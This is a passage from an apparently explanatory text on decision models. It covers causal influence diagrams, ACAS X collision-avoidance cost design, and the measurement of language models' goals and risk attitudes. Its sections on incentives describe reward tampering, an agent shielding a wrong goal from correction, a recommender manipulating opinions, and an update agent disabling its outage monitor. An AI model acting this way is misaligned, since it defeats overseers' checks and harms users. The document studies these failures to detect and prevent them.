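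Valuing the old plan in the corrected model also helps. Bhattacharjya and Shachter recommend such comparisons when an organisation prefers its current practice or a plan that is easier to carry out. In the drilling example, drilling without a test is worth $3.17 million, so an owner who wants to avoid testing can see that skipping the test costs $2.04 million.

### Finding incentives before the agent runs

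A designer can learn something from the diagram before entering any numbers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to identify what an agent might have a reason to influence. In these diagrams, every arrow except those into decisions stands for a causal effect, whereas an arrow in an ordinary influence diagram may stand for only a statistical association.

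Their central concept is the instrumental control incentive. Let $D$ be the decision, $X$ a variable and $U$ the total utility. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the utility that would result if $X$ responded to a decision $d$ while everything else responded to the agent's actual decision. The agent has an incentive to control $X$ if, under every optimal policy, there is a $d$ for which

$$E[U_{X_d}\mid o] \neq E[U\mid o],$$

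where $o$ is what the agent has observed. In other words, the agent's influence on $X$ would matter to its utility even if its decision affected nothing else.

The test for this on a diagram is much simpler. A diagram with one decision allows an incentive to control $X$ exactly when a path along the arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility:

$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U.$$

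Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The users' original opinions affect clicks, but the system can't change them, so no path from the decision passes through them. The users' opinions after reading the posts do lie on such a path, so the system may have a reason to change them. It might, for example, show posts that stir strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

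The proposed repair is to reward the system for clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences. This removes the path through changed opinions but keeps the one through predicted clicks, so the system still selects posts that people want. The repair works only if the separate model predicts what users would click if their opinions had not been changed. If its training data come from users whose opinions the system has already shifted, its predictions will reflect those shifted opinions.

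Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same test on agents that can alter their own feedback. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its designers want only diamonds in the goal area. At each step, the reward is

$$\theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal}).$$

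The settings should be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start out wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks. If the agent visits a user on the grid, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip a setting itself by standing on a particular square. With one diamond and two rocks, the correct settings allow a reward of at most 1 per step. If the agent changes both settings to +1 and brings everything to the goal, it earns 3 per step.

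The diagram shows the danger as a path from the action to the settings and on to the reward, bypassing the rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues compare several objectives:

| What the agent maximises | Its best behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | Change both settings to +1, then collect rocks and diamonds |
| The future as scored by its current settings, allowing for how later changes would alter its own actions | Avoid the user and the settings, then collect rocks |
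| The future as scored by its current settings, ignoring such changes | Leave the settings alone but don't avoid the user, then collect diamonds |
| The reward the designers intended, which it learns from the user | Visit the user as soon as possible, then collect diamonds |

An agent with the second objective doesn't corrupt its settings, but it protects a wrong goal from correction. The third objective solves both problems here, under assumptions shown in the diagram as missing arrows. One assumption is that the settings don't directly affect the world. It would fail if others could read the agent's settings and cooperated only with agents whose goals they liked, because the agent could then gain by changing its settings.

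The update agent could face the same temptation. Suppose the company penalises it for each outage that a monitoring program reports, and the agent has permission to change the program's settings:

```
[ Action ] -----> ( Outage ) -----> ( Report ) -----> < Utility >
     |                                  ^
     +-------> ( Monitor settings ) ----+
```

If the agent switches off the reports first, it loses nothing from a faulty update. Applying is then worth 95 to the agent instead of 45, and it would keep applying updates until the fault probability reached 60%. The lower path makes this incentive visible before anyone has estimated a probability. Withdrawing the agent's permission to change the settings removes the arrow from the action to the settings. Deleting the arrow from the drawing doesn't enforce anything, so the diagram is accurate only if the company's computers block the change.

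A path shows only that an incentive is possible. The agent may have a harmless reason to influence the variable, such as adjusting the monitor to detect faults earlier. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) separates incentives to control a variable directly from incentives to influence it for information. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and the test doesn't cover side effects. An agent whose utility omits outsiders' losses has no incentive to cause them, so its diagram passes the test even though the agent can still cause them.

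### Experiments with human readers

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether seeing inside a model helps people use it and catch its mistakes. In them, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some participants saw the formula's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments, and the researchers chose the two formulas so that their rounded predictions matched on nearly all of them.

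In the first two experiments, participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who used the eight-feature formula without seeing it. Both groups would have done better on average by accepting the predictions.

To test whether people catch mistakes, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced:

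| Experiment | Participants | Main change in design | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting this error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant effect with it |

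Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because a simple warning made the difference disappear. The explanation also fits their later analysis of the first two experiments, in which the visible eight-feature formula produced the worst estimates.

These participants were members of the public judging one apartment at a time, so the results are better evidence about users than about designers. The researchers used the formula's weights to design the difficult apartments. They noticed that the formula gave bathrooms so much weight that extra ones would produce absurd prices. Readable weights can evidently help someone look for cases where a model fails, even if they don't help someone price an apartment.

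A later experiment is more worrying for designers, because it asked people to check written rules. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to each judge 30 specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always or eventually within a period of time. A specification was valid if at least one plan could satisfy it and every such plan would win.

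Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. When a specification allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people found one winning plan and stopped looking. A reviewer of the update model could make the same mistake by checking only that it handles a sound update properly.

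Translating the symbols into English didn't significantly improve accuracy, and neither did presenting them as a decision tree. The 13 people who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors. They suggest showing reviewers several specifications and asking which is valid, or adding examples of the behaviour each one permits.

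*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) gives some evidence in favour of readable models. Participants predicting demand for bikes made smaller errors on average when they could see how the model worked, although this comparison is only descriptive. Letting participants adjust the model's predictions had a clearer effect. The average error was 128 for those who couldn't change them and 100 for those who could change them freely.

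None of these experiments asked people to find a planted error in a table of goals, beliefs and risk settings. The user study in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) has a more relevant design. Participants receive a set of costs and judge whether a robot's route is the best one under those costs. Until someone tests decision models directly, it is safer to combine reading the model with automatic checks. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes such checks for software specifications, testing whether a specification accepts correct outputs and rejects deliberately altered ones. In one evaluation, the checks exposed five faulty specifications that human labelling had missed. For the update agent, a designer could write 20 cases with obvious answers and run them after every edit.

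### Inspecting larger models

The model for choosing cancer treatments described earlier has almost 3,000 probabilities. A designer could vary them one at a time in about 3,000 runs, but there are about 4.5 million pairs and 4.5 billion sets of three. In the update example, the choice reversed only after three simultaneous changes, so checking probabilities singly or in pairs would not rule out such reversals.

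Software can do part of this work. Bhattacharjya and Shachter convert an influence diagram into a decision circuit, a network of additions, multiplications and choices of the largest value. One pass through the circuit computes the best plan, and a second pass computes how fast that plan's value changes with each entry. A designer could use these rates to rank all 3,000 entries.

The ranking can be misleading because it keeps the plan fixed. If the fault probability in the update model were 6%, the agent would hand over, and the value of handing over is 40 regardless of faults. The fault probability would then rank last, even though lowering it to 5% would reverse the choice. Bhattacharjya and Shachter avoid this for a single choice by computing the rates for every available plan, but the work grows with the number of plans. An agent that chooses between two actions after a test with two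 possible results has four plans, since it can respond to each result in two ways. After ten yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 patterns of results and 2<sup>1,024</sup> plans.

A bigger model also has more labels that a reader has to take on trust. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* warns that designers can't directly measure quantities such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's risk of reoffending, so they use student ratings or rearrests instead. A reader who sees the label "effectiveness" may not realise that the number measures popularity with students.

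The update model's most important belief could have the same flaw. Suppose its 5% "fault probability" comes from a database of faults reported by engineers, who report only two-thirds of the faults that occur. The true rate is then 7.5%. At that rate, applying the update is worth 17.5, and the agent should hand over. Checking the figure against the database would confirm the 5%, because the error is in how the company collects the records.

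## From written costs to behaviour in aircraft collision avoidance

Large airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. For decades this has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For its designated successor, ACAS X, engineers instead wrote a decision model and used a computer to work out the advice. They also published the costs in an early version of the model and the resulting behaviour, so ACAS X is a good test of how much of a system's behaviour its written goals explain.

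### Why the TCAS rules were hard to change

The US Congress required TCAS on airliners after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986 killed 226 people. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and extends their paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small, it issues an alert. To choose between a climb and a descent, it assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft.

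Pilots and sensors are less predictable than this, so engineers added many rules for exceptions. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that the reasons for some of these rules had been lost, and that fixing one part of the logic had caused unexpected problems in others. According to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013), version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

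A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, exposed the weakness of the approach, which is that engineers must change the rules for each unforeseen situation. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew obeyed an air traffic controller and descended too. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the second crew. Engineers later changed the rules to cover this case.

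The rules also produce many unnecessary alerts. In recordings from busy American airports, more than 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal operations. About half came while aircraft were deliberately passing each other 500 feet apart vertically.

### States, advisories and costs

The Federal Aviation Administration began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe an early model for two aircraft approaching head-on. Its state has five parts:

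| Part of the state | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, in steps of 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, in steps of 250 |
| Vertical speed of the other aircraft | the same |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 40 seconds |
| Current advisory and time until the pilot responds | 23 combinations |

The model has about 8.7 million states (21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23). Once a second, the system can stay silent, tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or change an earlier advisory. It can strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction.

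The model's beliefs are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. An aircraft that isn't following an advisory accelerates up or down at random. The pilot starts to respond exactly five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a changed one.

The goals are a short list of costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 |
| Reversed advisory | 0.01 |
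| Strengthened advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The negative cost in the last row is a small reward that encourages the system to end an alert once the danger has passed. The model has no separate risk setting. The solver minimises the expected total cost, so the system's caution comes from the ratio of the cost of a near collision to the cost of an alert.

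In the table, one near collision has the same cost as 100 alerts. A designer using swing weights would ask pilots or passengers for that ratio, but Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos did not. They describe the costs as "chosen somewhat arbitrarily", with the cost of an alert set low compared with that of a near collision.

### Working backwards from a collision

Dynamic programming turns these entries into advice. Let $J_k(s)$ be the lowest expected cost over the next $k$ seconds, starting from state $s$. With $J_0(s) = 0$, the solver repeatedly computes

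$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[\,C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s')\Big],$$

where $C$ is the immediate cost and $T$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$. This is the earlier equation for an MDP, with costs in place of utilities and a fixed number of steps in place of a discount factor.

A much smaller example shows how the costs spread backwards in time. Suppose that altitude is divided into levels, and that two aircraft collide, at a cost of 1, if they are on the same level at the last moment. Without an alert, the pilot's own aircraft stays on its level with probability 0.6, drifts up one level with probability 0.2, and drifts down one level with probability 0.2. Each second of telling the pilot to climb costs 0.01 and moves the aircraft up one level with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the aircraft stays on its level.

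| Own position | Best action and expected cost, 1 second before | Best action and expected cost, 2 seconds before |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | climb, 0.11 | climb, 0.03 |
| One level above | climb, 0.01 | climb, 0.011 |
| Two levels above | no alert, 0 | no alert, 0.002 |

One second before closest approach, an aircraft on the same level has a 0.6 chance of a collision if it does nothing. Climbing has an expected cost of 0.11, made up of 0.01 for the alert and 0.1 for the remaining chance of a collision. The solver then uses the first column of costs to compute the second. For example, the aircraft two levels above has a 0.2 chance of drifting to a level where the expected cost is 0.01, so staying silent has an expected cost of 0.002, which is less than the cost of an alert. The solver never has to list whole flight paths, which in the real model outnumber the particles in the universe,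 according to Kochenderfer and colleagues (2012).

In the early model, the computation took less than a minute and produced a 263-megabyte table. The table holds the expected cost of every available action in every state, not just the best action. Aircraft fly between the grid points, so the program has to average the costs stored at neighbouring points, which it couldn't do with actions such as "climb" and "descend".

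Some of the resulting behaviour surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. If both aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, ACAS X sometimes waits before alerting, because random movement may soon show which one will end up higher. The model contains no explicit instruction to wait. The early version also doesn't alert when less than five seconds remain, because in its pilot model nobody can respond in time. If the designers allow for faster pilots, it alerts later into the encounter, even though the costs are unchanged.

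In one simulated encounter, the system advised a descent because that had the lowest expected cost, at 0.012, compared with 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb. Most of the 0.012 was the cost of the alert itself, so a slightly higher alert cost would have delayed the advisory.

### Acting on uncertain measurements

The table assumes that the system knows the state, but its sensors are noisy. TCAS-type equipment measures bearing especially poorly, and the simulations gave it a typical error of 10 degrees. The program therefore keeps a probability $b(s)$ for each possible state, updates it after each measurement, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost:

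$$\pi(b) = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\,J(s,a).$$

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the other aircraft will pass safely and a 40% chance that it is on a dangerous course. If it will pass safely, silence costs 0 and an alert costs 0.01. If its course is dangerous, silence costs 0.5 and an alert costs 0.05. The probability-weighted average cost is 0.2 for silence and 0.026 for an alert, so the system alerts. A program that considered only the most likely state would stay silent.

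This method, known as QMDP, is a shortcut for solving a POMDP. It accounts for present uncertainty but assumes that the state will be fully visible one step later. An update agent that used it would have no reason to run a test, since the method assumes that any fault will be revealed at the next step anyway. The shortcut does little harm in collision avoidance because the choice of advisory hardly affects what the sensors reveal.

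The pilot's response is uncertain too. A later version of the model gives the pilot a 1 in 6 chance each second of starting to follow a first advisory. The program infers from the aircraft's vertical speed whether the pilot has started to follow it. In simulations, the logic built on this model performed better when pilots responded unexpectedly than the logic built on an exact five-second delay.

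Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested two probabilistic pilot models, and neither includes a pilot who does the opposite of what the system advises, as one crew did over Überlingen. They warn that the program's estimates may become unstable if pilots act in ways the model doesn't account for. A reader can list the responses a model allows, so writing the beliefs as a model makes such omissions easier to find, though it doesn't prevent them.

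The advantage over TCAS also depended heavily on how realistic the simulation was:

| Simulated encounters | Sensors | Near collisions per million, optimised logic | Near collisions per million, TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random accelerations | perfect | 1 | 61 |
| Random accelerations | noisy | 29 | 75 |
| Based on radar recordings | perfect | 61 | 154 |
| Based on radar recordings | noisy | 70 | 143 |

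In the first row, the aircraft moved much as the solver had assumed and the sensors made no errors. The sixtyfold advantage there says little about real flight. The twofold advantage in the last row is more informative, and the optimised logic achieved it while alerting in 20% of encounters, compared with 50% for TCAS. (The alert cost was 0.001 in the first two rows and 0.01 in the others.)

### Setting the costs by trial

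Even when nobody knows the right cost to assign to an alert, designers can compare how the system behaves at different costs. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied the alert cost from 0 to 1, solved the model for each value and plotted safety against the alert rate. An aviation authority can then choose a required level of safety and use the alert cost that meets it with the fewest alerts.

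The costs don't fix the behaviour by themselves, as another set of simulations shows:

| Logic | Alert cost | Near collisions per million | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model of aircraft movement | 0.01 | 875 | 93.2% |
| Worst of three models | 0.01 | 295 | 96.3% |
| Worst of three models | 0.1 | 2,900 | 83.1% |
| TCAS | none | 11,300 | 92.9% |

The first two versions have the same costs. The second is safer and alerts more often because, at every step, its solver assumes whichever of three levels of random movement would be worst. Someone who compared only the cost tables would expect the two to act alike. As with the ranges of probabilities described earlier, caution that comes from the beliefs can look like part of the goals.

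ACAS X went through a much longer version of this process. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds over fifteen months. In each round, analysts set the costs, solved the model by computer, and compared the result with TCAS in simulations. The simulations used millions of encounters generated from nine months of radar data, along with more than 100,000 recorded ones. The analysts then listed and ranked the problems, and changed existing costs or added new ones.

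The first round was safer than TCAS but would have been intolerable in a cockpit because it reversed its advice nearly five times as often. In one encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict.

| Early problem | Change to the costs | Final result compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Too many reversals | Higher cost for a reversal, infinite cost for any further one | About two-thirds fewer |
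| Too many disruptive climbs and descents | Higher alert cost, and a new cost that grows with the change in vertical speed | 28% fewer |

The infinite cost is a hard constraint, so the solver cannot choose a second reversal however dangerous the situation. It reflects the analysts' decision that confusing pilots repeatedly was never acceptable. The original cost of 0.01 did not capture that view, which the analysts discovered by watching what the system did.

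By the ninth round, the risk of a near collision with ACAS X was 1.48% of the risk with no system on board. The figure for TCAS was 3.60%, so the risk was 59% lower with ACAS X. The number of alerts also fell, by 59% according to the paper's summary and 50% according to its main text. Strengthened advisories rose by 6%, because ACAS X tends to start with mild advice and strengthen it if necessary.

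The improvement in alerts is probably somewhat overstated. Kochenderfer and colleagues (2012) explain that the recorded encounters were ones in which TCAS had alerted. Replaying them can show which alerts ACAS X would remove, but not which it would add in situations where TCAS didn't alert. The analysts also used these recordings to tune the costs, so the final comparison didn't test the system on new encounters. The safety figures don't have the first problem because they come from generated encounters, but all the figures come from the system's own developers.

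RTCA and EUROCAE, two organisations that write standards for aircraft electronics, published a standard for the airliner version in 2018 and one for unmanned aircraft in 2020. The airliner version uses the same coordination messages as TCAS, because aircraft with either system will fly in the same airspace for years.

### Parallel runways

Costs that work well in one setting can work badly in another. At many airports, two aircraft land side by side on parallel runways, sometimes only 700 feet apart. TCAS often alerts even though the aircraft are close together on purpose. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, Smith (2013) reports that parallel approaches accounted for 92.6% of the climb or descend advisories recorded at San Francisco over six months. Pilots often respond by switching these advisories off during the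 approach.

ACAS X at first did worse than TCAS on parallel approaches, issuing 10,363 advisories to TCAS's 7,580 in tests from 2012, even though it had fewer alerts overall. Kochenderfer and colleagues trace this to the model used for optimisation, which didn't include parallel approaches. An aircraft that swings slightly while lining up with its runway looks much like one that is turning into its neighbour's path.

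Penalising alerts more heavily everywhere would reduce the false alarms, but it would also weaken protection during the rest of the flight. Waiting for clearer evidence near the runway is also dangerous. Smith calculates that if runways are 3,000 feet apart and an aircraft suddenly veers 30 degrees towards its neighbour, the system may have only about ten seconds to alert.

The remedy was a separate variant, ACAS Xo, with its own settings. The crew selects the aircraft on the neighbouring approach, and Xo handles that aircraft while the standard logic, ACAS Xa, monitors all the others. Each variant can then have costs that suit its purpose.

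The cost function had about forty adjustable numbers by then, and their combined effects were hard to predict. Smith therefore let a computer choose the settings. It simulated some combinations, scored each by weighing collision risk against unnecessary alerts, and fitted a statistical model to predict how other combinations would perform. It then used those predictions to decide what to simulate next. Smith reports that the tuned system had a lower collision risk and fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS.

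This means that the designers' goals and value judgements are now in the score's weights and in the choice of encounters to simulate. The costs are whatever numbers happened to produce a good score, so there is no clear answer to whether 0.01 is the right cost for an alert.

### Approximations that change the advice

The grid changes the meaning of the costs. In the early model, a near collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet, and the altitude points are 100 feet apart, so only the point at zero has the full cost of 1 at the moment of closest approach. An aircraft 50 feet above the other is halfway between a point that costs 1 and a point that costs 0, so the solver assigns a cost of 0.5, although the cost should be 1 under the written definition.

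A finer grid reduces this error but takes more memory. Halving the steps for altitude and both vertical speeds would increase the number of states from 8.7 million to about 65 million. Adding variables takes even more memory. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos estimate that a single table for encounters in three dimensions would take over a terabyte.

They reduced this to 500 megabytes by splitting the problem. One table covers vertical movement for each possible time until the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. Another gives the probability of each of those times, based on horizontal movement. In flight, the program averages the costs in the first table, weighted by the probabilities in the second. The split works because the advisories affect only vertical movement.

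It also introduced a flaw. The solver stopped planning once the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally, on the assumption that the encounter was then over. That is reasonable for aircraft meeting head-on, which pass in a moment, but two aircraft flying nearly side by side can stay that close for many seconds, and the solver's calculations gave no benefit to alerting them. Continuing to plan for five more steps fixed this, making the system alert in such cases without changing the costs.

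When two intruders are nearby, modelling them together would take at least a hundred times as much memory as modelling one, so the program computes the costs for each intruder separately and then combines them. Adding the costs counts the cost of a single alert twice, which makes the system wait too long to alert in the situations where an early alert may matter most. Taking the larger of the two costs avoids this. In simulations with perfect sensors and no reward for silence, adding the costs led to 1,060 near collisions per million encounters, compared with 852 when the larger cost was used.

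The reward for silence, which the designers had added only to discourage alerts from lasting too long, also had a surprisingly strong effect. In the same simulations, the penalty for an alert was 0.001 and the reward was 0.0001 per second, so ten seconds of silence offset one alert. Restoring the reward raised near collisions from 852 to 1,140 per million and the share of encounters with a strengthened advisory from 5% to 14%. The system probably delayed alerts or ended them early because this earned more reward, and then had to issue stronger advisories.

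The worst failure came from assuming that two aircraft have the same information. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed a joint plan for a pair of aircraft that both carry the new system. With perfect sensors, the plan led to fewer near collisions than TCAS. With noisy sensors, each aircraft computed the plan from its own estimate of the situation, and near collisions rose to 165 per million, about twelve times the TCAS figure. In one encounter, each system calculated that its own aircraft was higher, so both instructed their pilots to descend. Changing the cost of a collision would not have given the two systems the same information. Requiring each aircraft to send a message that rules out incompatible manoeuvres reduced near collisions to 6.8 per million, half the TCAS figure.

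### Checking the finished table

An engineer can read five costs but not millions of table entries. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in their 2010 report that people might not be able to understand the computed logic directly, and that confidence in it would have to rest partly on the method that produced it. Developers therefore plot the advice for one slice of the table at a time, such as all cases where both aircraft are flying level.

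They can also reuse dynamic programming to check the result. The program follows the finished table instead of looking for the best action, and computes the probability of a near collision from every state. This takes eight seconds for the early model. Running simulations from each of the 8.7 million states would take about 17 years at a minute per state. The check finds the states where the advice works badly, but it relies on a model of how aircraft move and examines only the grid points.

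Formal verification covers situations that fall between the points. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) proves which advisories keep two aircraft apart under stated assumptions about how they move. It then compares these results with a development version of ACAS X and identifies cases where the system's advice conflicted with the proven safe conditions. Low average risk in simulation had not ruled out such cases. Developers can examine each one and decide whether the advice is wrong or the proof's assumptions are too strict.

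Compressing the table creates a further gap between the costs and the behaviour. The version for unmanned aircraft needs a larger table, and researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 small networks that take up less than three megabytes in total and replace a table of more than two gigabytes. The networks are still products of the written costs, but engineers cannot change the cost of a reversal inside them without producing a new table and training the networks again.

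Katz and colleagues built a tool that searches for inputs where a network breaks a stated rule. It proved that some rules always held for the networks it checked and found violations of others. One rule was that if an aircraft has plenty of vertical separation and has already been advised to turn gently left, the network should either repeat that advice or give none. The tool found a case where the network did neither. A designer can retrain the network on such cases or add a separate check that overrides it. Either way, someone first has to write down the rule, which was not in the cost table.

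## Setting and measuring goals and risk attitudes in language models

Engineers can compare the advice of a neural network that imitates the ACAS X table with the table itself, but a language model has no such table. Its developers write a reward, example answers or a list of principles. A training program then adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, without checking which goal produces that behaviour.

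### Several goals can earn the same reward

Suppose the company trains a language model to handle updates and bases its rewards on the figures in the update table. By chance, every faulty update in the training data lacks a digital signature. The model could learn to weigh the company's gains and losses or to apply any signed update, and both policies would earn the same reward in training. But if a signed update later shows clear signs of a fault, a model that weighs gains and losses will hand over the decision, while one that relies on signatures will apply the update.

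Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent competently pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in a platform game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

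In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested language models that had been trained to answer multiple-choice questions about gambles as a very risk-averse agent would. When the researchers asked the models how much of a budget to stake, without giving them answer options, the models often staked all of it. They had learned how to answer one type of question, and their caution did not carry over to the new format.

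Developers can also write principles, such as a constitution describing the character they want, and train a model to behave as if it had read them. People can read the principles, but the finished model uses the text only if someone puts it in the prompt. Training for one quality can also change another. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes models more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk appetite by 2% to 8%, and the added caution persisted despite prompts meant to counter it.

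### Checking the probabilities that a model states

Researchers cannot separate a language model's beliefs from its utilities using its choices alone, so those who want to infer its goal usually also ask it to state its probabilities. But the model's decisions may not depend on the probabilities it states.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) designed two tests that compare what a model says with what it does. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease, then ask it in a separate conversation what to do about the same patient. They also know which patients have the disease.

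The first test checks whether a model's actions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives 1,000 updates the same 5% chance of a fault, applies half of them and hands over the rest. If 2% of the applied updates and 8% of the others are faulty, its choices reflect information missing from its stated probability. The researchers predict the true outcome from the stated probability alone, then check whether adding the model's action improves the predictions.

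A model that gave random probabilities and made random choices would pass that test, so the second test checks whether the model acts on its stated probabilities. As the stated chance of disease rises, the model should shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable if the patient is ill. Neither test assumes a particular utility function. A model passes both exactly when some nearly rational agent could hold the stated probabilities and make the same choices.

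Across four medical settings, the stated probabilities imperfectly summarized what the models' choices revealed, but the gap was small for the strongest models. This is encouraging, though the tests can't detect a consistent distortion. A model that always stated twice the fault probability it acted on would pass both tests, because its statements would still rank the updates correctly and omit no information.

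### Fitting costs to a model's choices

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, went on to estimate what models' choices imply about their preferences. They used the same four settings: structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then looked for the costs of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the choices, assuming that a model picks action $a$ for patient $x$ with probability

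$$\Pr(a\mid x) = \frac{e^{-\bar\ell(a,x)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\bar\ell(a',x)}},$$

where $\bar\ell(a,x)$ is the expected cost of the action, calculated from the model's stated probability. Only the ratios between costs are meaningful.

The method depends heavily on the probabilities the model states. If a model starts handing over updates when it states a 5.45% chance of a fault, its choices imply that applying a faulty update is about 17 times as bad as handing over a sound one. If the model's stated probabilities are double the ones it acts on, the switch appears at 10.9% and the inferred ratio is about 8. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors in the probabilities and several ways of asking for them barely changed the results, but random errors are different from a consistent distortion such as this doubling.

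They scored each set of costs by how often it predicted the model's actual choice:

| Model | Costs that the model reports using | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs when the prompt includes the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

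The results in the first column are a reason not to rely on asking a model what its goals are, since the models generally exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed case than a false alarm. The results in the second column are better, but some models deferred almost every time in some settings. A cost function with almost no penalty for deferral would easily predict those choices, but we would learn little from it about the model's other priorities.

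The last column is the most surprising because repeating a model's own probability back to it gives it no new information, so it shouldn't change what an agent with fixed preferences does. Yet the models became more decisive, as if deferring had become less attractive. A designer can change the 5% in the update table without changing the 1,000, but in these models, entering a probability also changed the apparent utilities.

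The researchers also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The researchers then predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if it adopted the stated costs exactly and kept its beliefs. These predictions had a correlation of only 0.56 with the actual improvements, compared with 0.91 when the researchers used the costs that each model seemed to have adopted. The fitted costs therefore describe the models' behaviour usefully, but writing costs in a prompt is an unreliable way to set them.

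Supplying accurate probabilities tended to help slightly less where the fitted model predicted larger benefits from better beliefs (a correlation of −0.26). Allowing for the simultaneous change in costs raised the correlation to 0.75.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that hold across every domain. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a horse, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models' answers fitted such a function better, which the researchers took as evidence that coherent values emerge with scale. Yamin and colleagues contrast this with their own tasks, where models choose actions with uncertain consequences, and report that preferences inferred from such choices predict behaviour much better than stated ones. Their comparison does not directly test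 the utilities in *Utility Engineering*, because it used costs reported by the models as the stated preferences. A more basic problem is that a model required to choose will produce an answer even when it has no stable preference, as people do when forced to rank incomparable options. Utilities fitted to such answers may mean very little.

### Caution or low confidence

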